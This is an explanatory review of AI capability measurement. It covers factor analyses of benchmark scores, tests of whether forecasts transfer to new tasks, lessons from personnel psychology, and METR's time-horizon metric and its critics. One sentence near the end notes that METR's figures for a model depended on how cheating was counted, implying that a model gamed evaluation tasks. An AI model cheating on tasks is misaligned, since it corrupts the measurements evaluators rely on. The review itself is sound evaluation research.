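Researchers can see much of the evidence in the correlations between test scores before fitting a model. Tests of the same capability should correlate strongly with each other (psychologists call this *convergent* evidence) and less strongly with tests of other capabilities (*discriminant* evidence). The correlations below come from *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023), which analysed 29 language models released between 2020 and early 2023.

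| | GSM8K | MATH | CivilComments | ICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.30 |
| MATH (harder mathematics) | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.38 |
| CivilComments (spotting toxic comments) | 0.89 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| ICE (predicting the next word of English texts) | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 1.00 |

The two mathematics tests correlate at 0.96, and both correlate much less with next-word prediction. But GSM8K correlates almost as strongly with CivilComments, in which a model judges whether an online comment is toxic. Whatever the mathematics tests share with CivilComments is therefore broader than mathematics. It might be reasoning, as Burnell and colleagues' analysis suggests, or following instructions. Discriminant evidence thus depends on which tests the analyst picks for contrast. Someone who compared the mathematics tests only with next-word prediction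 might conclude that they had found a mathematical ability.

The same method could help decide whether choosing hypotheses and abandoning dead ends in research are one ability or two. An evaluator would need at least two tests of each, in different formats, because tests with the same format may correlate for that reason alone. If the tests of choosing hypotheses correlate with the tests of abandoning dead ends as strongly as they do with each other, that supports the view that there is one ability. If the correlations between the two groups are clearly weaker, the evaluator should keep the two components separate.

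### Why the number of factors is unsettled

In studies of language models, scores on most tests correlate positively, but the number of factors found varies between studies. The two earliest studies are now mainly of historical interest because the models they covered are much weaker than current ones. Burnell and colleagues used 27 tasks and chose three factors with the Hull method, which balances fit against simplicity. They named the factors comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. They attributed the poor fit, 0.70 on an index where 0.90 is the usual minimum, to the small sample. A second, Bayesian analysis also gave three factors.

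Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, studied 591 models on 12 tests. They used confirmatory factor analysis, in which the analyst specifies which tests belong to which factor and then checks how well that structure fits the scores. They first tried dividing the tests among several human abilities, but the fit was not acceptable. They settled on a model with a *general factor*, a single dimension that accounts for most of the correlation among the tests, and a narrower factor for knowledge and reading. The general factor accounted for 66% of the variance, compared with 40% to 50% in typical human samples. They declined to call it artificial general intelligence, partly because none of the tests covered spatial ability.

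More recent studies disagree on the number of factors. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) kept one in its analysis of recent models, but reports that Maimon and colleagues found eight in 2026. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) kept five, although the first was much larger than the rest.

| Study | Models | Tests | Rule for choosing the number | Factors |
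|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Hull method | 3 |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | Fit of models specified in advance | 1 general, 1 narrower |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | Kaiser's rule and a threshold for cumulative variance | 8 |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | Parallel analysis | 5 |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | Parallel analysis | 1 |

The number of factors found in the same data can depend on the rule used to choose it. On Zhu's data, parallel analysis and Kaiser's rule both give one factor, but an information criterion that favors extra factors whenever they improve the fit enough gives four.

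The factors found also depend on the choice of tests. Burnell and colleagues found a language-modelling factor in data that included four tests of language modelling. With only one such test, the variance it didn't share with the other tests would have been treated as unique to it, and no language-modelling factor could have appeared. The number of factors can't be a count of a model's abilities, because it depends partly on which kinds of test designers happened to make several times.

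### Kearns and the effect of model size

A general factor could also arise because some models are larger than others. Similarly, shoe size correlates with reading ability among children aged 5 to 15, because older children have bigger feet and read better. Comparing children of the same age removes most of that correlation. It would also shrink the correlation between reading and arithmetic, but probably not eliminate it.

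Kearns looked for a similar effect in open models from a public leaderboard that closed in March 2025. The tests were 19 multiple-choice subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, such as detecting sarcasm and tracking shuffled objects. In an ordinary factor analysis, the first factor carried 72% of the *communal variance*, the variance the tests share. Parameter count accounted for 47% of the differences between models on that factor. When Kearns removed the part of each score that parameter count predicted, the average correlation between subtasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48.

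The evidence supports a weaker conclusion than Kearns's claim that the general factor is an illusory stand-in for size. Size explains only about half of the factor, and the subtasks still correlate at 0.48 after adjusting for size. Size may also cause general ability, just as children's reading and arithmetic really improve with age. In that case, adjusting for size removes part of what the analyst wants to measure.

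In his alternative, the *structured capabilities model*, a model's size partly determines its capabilities, which in turn determine its scores, with a separate error for each test. Kearns also replaces the straight line between capability and score with an S-shaped curve, which starts at the score a model would get by guessing and flattens near 100%. In practice, he transforms the scores before fitting. A score *s* on a test with guessing rate *c* becomes the logarithm of (*s* − *c*)/(1 − *s*), apart from constants. On questions with two options, scores of 75%, 95% and 99% become 0, 2.2 and 3.9, so the four points from 95% to 99% count for about three-quarters as much as the twenty from 75% to 95%.

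With this model, three sizeable factors replaced the dominant one, explaining 41%, 36% and 14% of the communal variance. Stretching the scores without including size gave almost the same result (41%, 37% and 14%), so the shape of the curve accounts for nearly all the change. Including size improved two statistics that balance fit against the number of parameters, but the ordinary measures of fit became slightly worse.

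Kearns also tested how well his model predicted scores on a subtask that he had left out when estimating the capabilities. He used the lowest-scoring 80% of AI models to estimate how the capabilities related to that subtask, then predicted the scores of the top 20%, which resembles forecasting stronger systems. The average squared error was 1.156, compared with 1.473 for a method based on principal components and 3.561 for one based on size alone. His model did better than principal components on 12 of the 19 subtasks, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.637).

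That significance test treated the two sets of errors as unrelated, although both came from the same subtasks. Pairing the errors by subtask gives p of about 0.18, which is still inconclusive. About 70% of the average advantage comes from a single subtask, on temporal sequences. The result is encouraging, but it doesn't show that capabilities estimated this way generally transfer better.

### Zhu's test of economic benchmarks

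Zhu used factor analysis to examine whether "economic" benchmarks, which imitate paid work or tasks with many steps and tools, measure something in recent models that older academic tests miss. Leaderboards now include these benchmarks. If the benchmarks do measure something different, buyers and regulators have a reason to look at them separately.

His data came from the public leaderboard of Artificial Analysis on 6 July 2026. It listed 548 configurations, counting each reasoning setting of a model separately. Only 96 had scores on all twelve benchmarks in the study. Four of the twelve were economic: GDPval (professional tasks), Terminal-Bench v2.1, τ³-Banking and τ²-Bench. The others covered subjects such as science questions, physics problems and following instructions.

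Zhu kept one factor because parallel analysis clearly supported only one. The largest eigenvalue was 9.53, far above the 1.79 that random data would rarely exceed, while the second was 0.91, well below its threshold of 1.57. A single factor accounts for 100% of the common variance by definition, so he had to extract more than one to measure how dominant the first was. When he extracted three, the first accounted for 74.5%.

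Most developers of recent models don't publish their size, so Zhu adjusted for release date instead. The first factor tracked the date fairly closely (R² = 0.505). He fitted a straight line from date to score for each benchmark and repeated the factor analysis on the residuals. The general factor's share fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, whereas it should have collapsed if the factor were only a shared upward trend. The 95% interval for this drop of 14.9 percentage points ran from −5.3 to 32.7, so the data are compatible with no change or even a small rise.

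The result also depends on what counts as one model. Zhu originally planned to use one row for each underlying model. On those 89 rows, the drop was 24.1 points, above the 15-point threshold he had set in advance. In his main analysis, it was 14.9 points, just below the threshold. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) found a comparable drop in 19 earlier models on five benchmarks, where removing the date trend reduced the first principal component's share of total variance from 90% to 77%. Release date probably explains part of the general factor, but neither study establishes how much. The date effect is also partly real, because newer models have better data and training methods.

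Zhu planned to treat economic capability as separate only if parallel analysis, after the date adjustment, kept a factor on which all four economic benchmarks loaded clearly more than on any other. Parallel analysis kept only one factor, and he reports that the hypothesis failed. When he extracted three factors anyway, the economic benchmarks loaded on the same one, at 0.84, 1.01, 0.54 and 0.50. But so did a test of broad knowledge (0.69), which he had not classed as economic, and Terminal-Bench Hard (0.82), which he had planned to count as economic but classed as scientific coding in the study. This factor might represent agentic work, or something less specific. Zhu treats it as a hypothesis for someone else to test on new data.

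The advance plan makes his negative result somewhat more credible, since he could have reported the three-factor pattern as a discovery. But the plan is weaker evidence than a public registration, because he deposited it publicly only after he captured the leaderboard. His file records date it to 59 minutes before the capture.

### Predicting a benchmark from the others

Zhu then asked a different question about the same data. If one number sums up a model's general ability, a prediction from that number should be as good as a prediction from several factors. He tested this by leaving out one benchmark at a time, a method whose general logic also applies to new kinds of task. For each economic benchmark, the procedure was:

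1. Remove the benchmark from the table and divide the 96 configurations into five groups.
2. Set one group aside and estimate three factors from the other four groups, using only the remaining eleven benchmarks.
3. Fit one prediction of the missing benchmark from the three factors, and another from the plain average of the eleven scores.
4. Apply both to the group set aside, record the squared errors, and repeat with each of the other groups.

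Estimating the factors afresh each time matters, because factors that already included the withheld configurations would leak information about them into the prediction.

The three factors predicted the withheld economic scores slightly better than the plain average, explaining 81% of the variance compared with 77%. On the standardised scale, they reduced squared error by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055), about a sixth of the error left by the average. The improvement was clear on three of the four economic benchmarks, but the interval for τ²-Bench included zero.

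These figures come from ridge regression, a linear method that shrinks its weights to avoid overfitting. Another linear method gave almost the same gain. But with two methods based on decision trees, the plain average predicted better on all four benchmarks, by 0.23 in squared error with random forests and by 0.18 with gradient boosting. Zhu points out that the tree methods predicted worse than ridge regression in every version and got even worse with three inputs, which is plausible with only 96 rows. This is a reasonable argument for trusting the linear result more. But the plan did not specify a method, so the gain needs to be confirmed on new data.

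The test suggests that the whole set of benchmarks has more than one useful dimension, but the gain is not evidence of a distinctly economic capability. The three factors also predicted the eight other benchmarks better, by an average of 0.048. And when Zhu withheld one economic benchmark, the data still included the other three, along with Terminal-Bench Hard, which is closely related to one of them.

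### Why the two tests can disagree

Parallel analysis found one factor, yet three factors predicted better than a single average. An invented example shows that both results can be correct. Suppose twelve benchmarks all correlate 0.75 with each other, except for one pair that correlates 0.90. The two largest eigenvalues are then about 9.3 and 0.4. With 96 systems, the second is far below the threshold of 1.57, so parallel analysis keeps one factor. But if an analyst wants to predict one benchmark in the pair, a plain average of the other eleven explains about 75% of its variance, while a formula that gives its partner extra weight explains about 84%.

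Parallel analysis can therefore miss a dimension that affects only a few tests, because the dimension carries too little of the total variance. A prediction test can detect it from the smaller errors on those tests. Early test sets for a new capability will probably contain only one or two tests of any newly suspected component, so a result of "one factor" from parallel analysis isn't a good enough reason to drop that component.

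### The two-test protocol and its limit

Zhu recommends that designers of a new benchmark run both tests. In the structural test, they adjust every benchmark for release date, fit factors to the remaining scores, and check whether the new benchmark separates from the general factor. In the predictive test, they withhold the new benchmark and check whether several factors predict it better than the plain average does. Zhu interprets the results as follows:

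- If the benchmark passes both tests, it adds a construct.
- If it passes only the predictive test, it has something in common with the other benchmarks beyond general ability, but doesn't form a factor of its own.
- If it passes neither, it measures the general trend of progress again.

The last interpretation fails for an entirely new capability. Suppose a tester adds the first benchmark for component B to a set of benchmarks that all require component A. A common factor has to influence at least two benchmarks, so everything distinctive about B goes into the new benchmark's unique part, and the structural test finds no separate factor. Several factors also won't predict scores on the new benchmark better than the average does, because none of the other benchmarks contains information about B. The new benchmark therefore fails both tests, although it is the only one that measures B. Zhu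 acknowledges that the predictive test assumes some existing benchmarks are related to the new one, and that a benchmark for something they don't represent needs an external criterion.

A tester can partly resolve the ambiguity by running the new benchmark twice on each system. If the two sets of scores correlate 0.90, about 90% of the variance is repeatable. If the other benchmarks predict 85% of the variance, only about 5% is both repeatable and unexplained, and the new benchmark is largely redundant. If they predict only 30%, about 60% is repeatable and unexplained, so the new benchmark measures something the others miss. This could still be something irrelevant, such as the effect of an unusual answer format. To check, the tester would have to build two or three more tests of B in different formats and see whether they agree, or compare the scores with results outside the test.

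### Factors describe a population

Factor analysis works on differences between systems, so a skill that every system has to the same degree produces no factor. For example, if all the models on a leaderboard understand English instructions equally well, that skill won't appear in the results, even though every answer depends on it. Two unrelated skills will look like one factor if developers have always improved them together. The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson pointed out in 1916 that a general factor can also arise when each test draws on many small, independent processes and the tests share some of them. Krakauer therefore distinguishes a general factor, which is a statistical summary of the scores, from a general ability that causes them. Language models clearly show a general factor, but the correlations alone cannot establish that a general ability causes the scores.

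The population of AI models is also unusual. Kearns notes that developers may release only the models that did well in their own tests, and that the available models change much faster than human abilities do. Many are variants of the same underlying model, so they are not the independent draws that the usual statistics require, and the stated margins of error may be too narrow.

In the earlier example, twenty systems were each exactly as good at component B as at component A. Factor analysis of separate tests of A and B would have found one factor. Once system Q is added, scoring 90% on A and 20% on B, one factor can no longer describe all 21 systems, although the first twenty have not changed. A developer could produce a system like Q by using a training method that improves A but not B.

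Real models show signs of such changes. In Burnell and colleagues' data, instruction-tuned models, which had been trained to follow requests, tended to score higher on the reasoning factor (a correlation of 0.44) and lower on the language-modelling factor (−0.50). Instruction tuning therefore seems to have raised one ability and lowered another, although the tuned models may also have differed in other ways.

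Krakauer suggests that a larger shift came with models trained to reason at length before answering. On four benchmarks, the first component accounted for 92% of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among four models from September 2024 onwards. Four models are far too few to establish a trend, and Krakauer presents these results as provisional. Some of the benchmarks were also close to their ceiling by then, which could explain the fall, because correlations shrink when all the scores are nearly the same.

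An evaluator can check whether a new system fits the old pattern by predicting each of its scores from the others and looking for large errors. In Zhu's data, for instance, a version of Grok 4.3 without extended reasoning scored 1.14 standard deviations higher on GDPval than expected from its other results. But this check can find a misfit only on a test that someone has run.

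## Testing whether predictions carry over to new kinds of task

Factors and correlations describe tests already run, but people who rely on an evaluation mostly want to know about untested work. A *transfer test* checks a prediction about such work. The evaluator fits a rule to results on some tasks, uses it to predict results on a different kind of task that was left out of the fitting, and compares the prediction with the actual results. The significance of a correct prediction depends on how much the withheld tasks differ from the rest.

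### A ladder of transfer tests

Suppose an evaluator has an agent's results on 200 research projects, each marked on ten points, such as whether the code runs and whether the conclusion follows from the data. The evaluator can withhold a few marks, whole projects or something larger:

| Withheld from the fitting | Example | What an accurate forecast supports |
|---|---|---|
| Items | Two of the ten marks on each project | Filling in missing marks on projects the agent has already attempted |
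| Tasks | Forty projects chosen at random | Forecasts for more projects of the same kinds |
| Task families | Every project about cleaning training data | Forecasts for new kinds of project in the same test |
| Benchmarks | A test that another organisation built | Forecasts across a change of designer, format and grader |
| Real settings | Projects that a laboratory wanted done anyway | Forecasts for that laboratory's work |

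A prediction rule's success on tasks similar to those it was fitted to is not evidence that it will work on less similar ones. Evaluators can also overestimate how different their test tasks are. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) groups similar tasks into families, one of which consists of making crosswords of different sizes. If an evaluator fits the rule to 3×3 crosswords and tests it on withheld 5×5 ones, an accurate forecast shows little about other kinds of task.

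The number of task families withheld limits how far the result generalizes, however many items each family contains. If the forecasts are accurate for all ten withheld families, they could still fail for up to 26% of all such families, at 95% confidence. This assumes the ten are a random sample of the families that matter. If only one benchmark is withheld and the forecast for it is accurate, the upper limit is 95%.

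Failures on the tasks that differ most from the original tests are hard to interpret because so much changes at once. If an agent does worse than predicted in a real laboratory, it may lack an ability, but it may also have met unfamiliar software or a stricter reviewer. An evaluator who has also tested intermediate tasks can see where the forecasts started to go wrong.

### Written forecasts and a baseline to beat

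The evaluator should write down the forecast before running the withheld tasks. The record should give the expected success rate for each kind of task, a margin of error, the harness and budget, and the size of error that would count against the rule. Raters should also finish rating the new tasks before anyone sees the results, because they may rate a task as harder once they know the agent failed it.

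The forecast should also beat a simple alternative. Suppose an agent succeeded on 60% of familiar tasks, so the simple forecast gives it a 60% chance of success on each of 100 new tasks. The evaluator's rule instead gives it a 70% chance on 50 of them and a 20% chance on the other 50. The agent then succeeds on 32 of the tasks with the higher forecast and 8 of those with the lower one. A common measure of accuracy is the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting success as 1 and failure as 0, so lower is better. The simple forecast scores 0.28 and the rule 0.185. Someone who had known the overall success rate of 40% in advance, but nothing about individual tasks, would have scored 0.24, so the rule's advantage didn't come only from predicting the average better.

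Release date is a useful baseline for forecasts about many AI systems, since newer systems do better on almost everything. Zhu similarly used a plain average of eleven benchmark scores as a baseline for three factors.

### When old results determine new ones

If an evaluator knows how often an agent succeeds at each level of demand, and how common each level is among the new tasks, the forecast is a weighted average:

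expected success on new tasks = sum over demand levels of (success at that level × that level's share of the new tasks)

In this invented example, the familiar tasks are mostly easy and the new ones mostly hard:

| Demand level | Agent's success | Share of familiar tasks | Share of new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95% | 70% | 10% |
| Middle | 70% | 20% | 30% |
| High | 30% | 10% | 60% |
| Expected success overall | | 83.5% | 48.5% |

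The agent's ability is the same in both columns. Its expected success falls by 35 percentage points only because the mix of tasks changes, so a lower success rate on real work than on a benchmark doesn't by itself show that the benchmark measured the wrong thing.

The formula holds under two conditions. One is that the listed demands include everything that affects success and differs between the old and new tasks. Suppose the hardest new tasks also require the agent to notice when a supervisor's instructions are out of date, which no familiar task required, and this cuts its success rate on them from 30% to 15%. The true rate on the new tasks is then 39.5%, but the formula predicts 48.5%. As with component B in the example of systems P and Q, the old data could not have shown this, because the extra demand never varied across the old tasks.

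The other condition is that the old tasks cover the same levels as the new ones. If the evaluator had no results at the high level, success there could be anything from 0 to 100%, and the forecast for the new mix would range from 30.5% to 90.5%. Assuming that an agent never does better on harder tasks lowers the upper limit to 72.5%. Narrowing the range further would require a guess about how the curve continues.

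Having only a few test tasks at some level causes a milder version of this problem. With 200 familiar tasks in the proportions above, only 20 are at the high level. The new mix gives those 20 tasks six times as much weight, which raises the margin of error from about 4 percentage points to about 13. An evaluator who expects hard tasks in the new setting should therefore include more of them in the test, even if they are rare in the old setting.

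### Pearl and Bareinboim on transportability

The computer scientists Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim worked out a general theory of when findings from one setting hold in another, which they call *transportability*. In their method, an investigator draws a diagram of what causes what and marks each variable whose causes may work differently in the new setting. The weighted average is valid if none of the marked differences can still affect the outcome once the listed variables are known.

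One of their examples is a medical trial in Los Angeles whose results someone wants to use in New York, where the mix of ages is different. If age is the only difference that matters, the investigator can weight the effect at each age by that age's share of New York's population. But suppose the trial recorded language skills, which depend partly on age, instead of age itself. If the two cities have the same mix of ages and differ only in how well people of a given age speak the language, the Los Angeles result applies unchanged, and weighting by language skill would introduce an error.

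Suppose an AI tends to do worse on test tasks with longer descriptions, and a company's task descriptions are longer still. A lower forecast for the AI's performance at the company makes sense if the company's projects are more complicated, but not if its managers are just wordy. The scores and word counts from the test are the same in both cases, so the evaluator has to find out why the company's descriptions are longer.

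The diagram can't reveal a cause that nobody thought of. An evaluator who leaves out a demand also leaves out its arrow, and the formula will then appear valid. But the diagram lets other people see which differences the evaluator has assumed don't matter and test some of those assumptions.

### What personnel psychologists learned

Employers had a version of this problem long before AI. A hiring test could predict job performance at one company but not at another, and for decades many psychologists concluded that every employer needed its own study. In 1977 Frank Schmidt and John Hunter argued that small samples caused much of this variation. If a test's true correlation with job performance is .25 everywhere and each company studies 68 workers, sampling error has a standard deviation of (1 − .25²)/√67, or about .11, so 95% of the studies will find correlations between about .03 and .47.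 A reader could easily mistake the extremes for real differences between workplaces.

Schmidt and Hunter's method, *validity generalisation*, pools the studies and subtracts the variation expected from sampling error and other statistical problems. If little variation remains, an employer can use the pooled figure without a new study. In their 1998 review, they estimated the correlation between general mental ability and job performance at .51, after correcting for unreliable performance ratings and for employers observing only the people they hire.

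Paul Sackett and colleagues argued in 2022 that psychologists had overcorrected for employers' selection of applicants, and they estimated the same correlation at .31. In the data behind the 1998 review, the correlation also varied with the complexity of the job, from .23 in the least complex jobs to .58 in the most complex, so even the best-known evidence for generalisation shows that the demands of the job matter.

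An evaluator of AI systems could borrow the subtraction to check whether forecast errors across twenty task families are larger than the small number of runs would explain. But a correlation that generalises predicts only which systems will do better than others. If every system's success rate fell by half in a new setting, the correlation would not change. Validity generalisation also draws on studies of people, whose mix of abilities changes more slowly than that of AI models.

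C. H. Lawshe introduced *synthetic validity* in 1952 for employers with too few workers for a validation study. Psychologists break jobs into components, use data from many jobs to estimate how well a test predicts performance on each component, and combine the estimates according to the mix of components in the new job. Suppose a test correlates .40 with performance at diagnosing faults and .20 with performance at dealing with customers, and the two kinds of performance correlate .25 with each other. If the two count equally in a new job, the test's predicted correlation with overall performance is (.40 + .20)/√(1 + 1 + 2 × .25), or .38. If dealing with customers counts three times as much as diagnosing faults, the prediction falls to .29.

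In a US Army project around 1990, equations that researchers built from job components predicted soldiers' performance nearly as well as equations fitted to each job. But an equation fitted to one job also worked almost as well for other jobs. A general ability that helps in every job would produce the same pattern, so the result is weak evidence that the breakdown into components was right. This is why it matters to compare predictions with a simple baseline, such as an equation fitted to a different job.

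Synthetic validity also relies on experts to choose and weight the components, and it usually adds them up. Adding them would be a mistake for a research agent if abandoning dead ends is a bottleneck. The method is still the closest precedent for forecasting an agent's success on a new project from separate measurements of the components.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR's time horizon is a much simpler forecast. It uses a single demand, the time a skilled person needs for the task. For the original version in 2025, Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks, most of them in software. The shortest involved choices such as which of four files was most likely to contain a password, and others took a person many hours. METR timed skilled people on most of the tasks and used estimates for the rest. For each AI model, the researchers then fitted a *logistic* curve:

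log-odds of success = α − β × log₂(human time)

The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 50% chance has odds of 1 and log-odds of zero. The 50% time horizon is therefore the task length at which the right-hand side equals zero. The constant β sets how quickly success declines as tasks get longer.

Ho (2025), in *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the original study, had a 50% horizon of about an hour and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. The odds of success fall from 4 to 1 at 15 minutes to 1 to 1 at an hour, which is two doublings of task length, so each doubling halves the odds. An eight-hour task is three doublings beyond an hour, which gives odds of 1 to 8, or an 11% chance of success. For a 99% chance, the task would have to take a person about 36 seconds.

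Those last two figures depend heavily on the shape of the curve. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord considers an alternative in which an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task. An agent with a one-hour half-life, meaning that it succeeds on half of one-hour tasks, would succeed on 84% of 15-minute tasks, close to the logistic curve's 80%. But it would succeed on only 0.4% of eight-hour tasks. Two curves that nearly agree on tasks of familiar length can therefore differ by a factor of almost 30 on longer ones.

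Kwa and colleagues found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. If that continued, horizons would reach one working month (167 hours) between late 2028 and early 2031. These figures are now out of date. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on METR's early-2026 update, puts the doubling time for models from 2024 onwards at about three and a half months.

### Checks outside the original tasks

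Kwa and colleagues knew that their tasks were tidier than most work, and they made three checks. In one, they scored the longer tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, such as whether the situation changes while the agent works or whether a resource is limited. Among tasks of similar length, models did worse on the messier ones, so duration does not capture everything that makes a task hard for models. Models improved at similar rates on the messier and tidier halves, but this comparison covered only models from 2023 and 2024.

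METR also applied the method to SWE-bench Verified, using estimates of how long each problem takes a person. Horizons again grew exponentially, but they doubled about every 70 days, compared with every 104 days on METR's own tasks for models from 2024. The estimates were too low for the easiest problems, which made the weaker models' horizons too short and the later models' gains look larger than they were.

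For the third check, agents worked on a small set of issues from METR's own code. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix these issues as the people who maintained the code. The agents' results were compatible with their time horizons if METR used the contractors' times. If an issue takes a maintainer 10 minutes and a contractor 100, the curve for an agent with a one-hour horizon predicts 86% success from the maintainer's time and 38% from the contractor's. How long a task takes depends partly on who does it, much as language skill in Pearl and Bareinboim's example depends on more than age. A company that looks up its own engineers' times on METR's curve will therefore overestimate how often agents succeed.

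Only the third check, on repositories, comes close to testing transfer, because it compared old horizons with new results. But it used few tasks, all in code that METR maintains. The messiness comparison used only METR's tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, the researchers fitted new horizons instead of using the old ones to forecast scores. They showed that a similar trend recurs, but not that a horizon measured on one kind of task predicts performance on another.

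Horizons in other fields vary much more. Thomas Kwa, writing for METR in January 2026, reports that horizons for mathematics were fairly similar to those for software, but those for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models perceived the screen poorly. Ho cites OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks. People took a median of 112 seconds on these tasks and scored about 73%. A one-hour horizon would imply 97% success on tasks of that length, but the best systems scored a little over 40% in May 2025.

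In some fields, longer tasks are not reliably harder for AI. Kwa notes that on SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, a job's price did not correlate with a model's success, although price should roughly track the hours involved, and he doesn't know why. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, cite evidence that the time a task takes humans is only weakly related to AI success in video understanding and across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. For such work, a horizon estimated from software tasks may be wrong by a large factor, and the idea of a single horizon may not apply.

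### A test on withheld task families

Nguyen and Fithian also tested METR's method on withheld task families within the suite. They used results from 26 AI models on METR's later set of 228 tasks, which has 79 families. They divided the families into five groups, fitted each rule to four groups and predicted the results on the fifth. Their baseline was METR's logistic curve with the same β for every AI model. Their first alternative lets difficulty rise unevenly with human time, and another also allows for tasks that are unusually hard or easy for their length.

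Both alternatives predicted better than the baseline on all 12 accuracy measures. Tasks that take a person between 2 and 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. A model whose horizon rises from 3 to 30 minutes has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon rises from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although METR's chart shows both as tenfold gains. Predictions improved mostly for older models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the baseline and both alternatives gave nearly the same curves.

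They also calculated each model's general ability on the suite without converting it to minutes. After rescaling, these abilities matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), more closely than their own improved horizons did. METR's figures may therefore mainly measure ability at METR's kind of software task, with minutes as the unit. The rising trend would still hold, but it would be riskier to read a horizon literally as the length of job that someone can hand over to a model.

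Repeated attempts at the same task give further evidence that a task's duration doesn't fully capture how hard it is for a model. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR runs each task six times. If GPT-5 had a 50% chance of succeeding on each run, only about 3% of the tasks would produce six successes or six failures, not two-thirds.

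GPT-5's average success rate on two-hour tasks can still be accurate for new tasks if they have the same mix. But suppose 60% of a company's two-hour tasks are a kind GPT-5 always fails, 20% are a kind it always completes, and it succeeds half the time on the rest. Its success rate will be 30%, even though the tasks are no longer than before. To foresee this, the company would have to know what distinguishes the tasks GPT-5 always fails, and it can't learn that from how long tasks take people.

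### What METR claims and what critics dispute

Kwa corrects several common misreadings of time horizons. A two-hour horizon doesn't mean that an AI works alone for two hours, or that people can safely delegate any task shorter than that. The estimates are also imprecise. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR's estimate was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR's tasks are self-contained, whereas most projects that take people months involve working with others. METR had no tasks in which an agent works with a person over several exchanges, so its data can't be used to tell whether a three-year horizon would mean doing a three-year project alone or with a manager's regular feedback.

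Kwa has more confidence in the long-run trend than in any single model's figure. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that even the trend is unreliable. He objects that METR recruited its human testers mainly through its employees' professional networks, had only about three successful attempts per task, and paid testers by the hour, which rewarded slow work despite bonuses for speed. He also estimates that about a third of the tasks in METR's main set had public solutions.

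METR replies that an error affecting all times equally would change the length of the horizons but not how fast they double. Witkin answers that the errors are probably unequal, because specialists might save far more time on long tasks than on short ones. Kwa says the task lengths span a factor of roughly 10,000, which is 13.3 doublings. Suppose the recorded times are correct for the shortest tasks but five times too long for the longest, with the error growing steadily in between. The true span would then be 11 doublings, and a doubling time of seven months would become about eight and a half months.

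With errors of that kind, the true trend would therefore be only modestly slower, but a long horizon could be a fifth of its reported length. Witkin's criticism thus applies more to the level than to the long-run trend. It also applies somewhat to recent changes in the trend, since most of the longer tasks have only estimated times. Kwa credits his colleague Tom Cunningham with pointing out that METR could be misjudging the acceleration in 2025 for this reason. Further argument about the existing times would settle less than a study suggested by a reader of Witkin's essay, in which critics would first predict in writing how a differently recruited and paid group would score.

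*How to game the METR plot* argues that the logistic formula makes the trend almost certain to continue, since a new model that solves one more task will fall roughly on the trend line. This objection is somewhat persuasive where long tasks are scarce. But Nguyen and Fithian note that release dates are not used to fit the horizons, so the formula does not force the horizons to grow exponentially with time.

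In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus points out that a 50% success rate is a low standard and that the tasks cover only software development. METR replies to the first point that 80% horizons show a very similar trend. But Kwa concedes that the 80% figures are not independent evidence, because a two-parameter curve can't fit high and low success rates separately. He estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 very diverse tasks at each length. Marcus is right that the graph doesn't establish reliability, but it also doesn't show that reliability has stopped improving.

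Evidence from companies' own work poses a more direct challenge. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reports that between June and October 2026, the length of internal research task that OpenAI's systems complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly than extrapolations from METR's chart implied. Because he compared real results with extrapolated horizons, the extrapolation may have been wrong, the horizon may not carry over from test tasks to real research, or both.

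### Where the measure stands now

Estimating a model's time horizon requires tasks that the model fails as well as tasks that it completes. By the spring of 2026, METR was running short of long tasks that the best models failed. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, and METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that the interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. METR's June figures for GPT-5.6 Sol also depended heavily on how METR counted cheating.

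METR has tried a measure that does not depend on a supply of longer tasks, called the *expenditure horizon*. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes it as the budget at which an AI and a person achieve the same improvement. METR tested it on a public contest in which the goal is to train a small language model as fast as possible. People needed about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500, for each 1% gain in speed, though METR considers that figure very uncertain. Six AI models, with up to $10,000 per run, had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300. The best two, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, improved the speed by about 1% and 1.5%. The task is closer to open-ended research than most of METR's older ones, but a single task can't show whether the result carries over to others.

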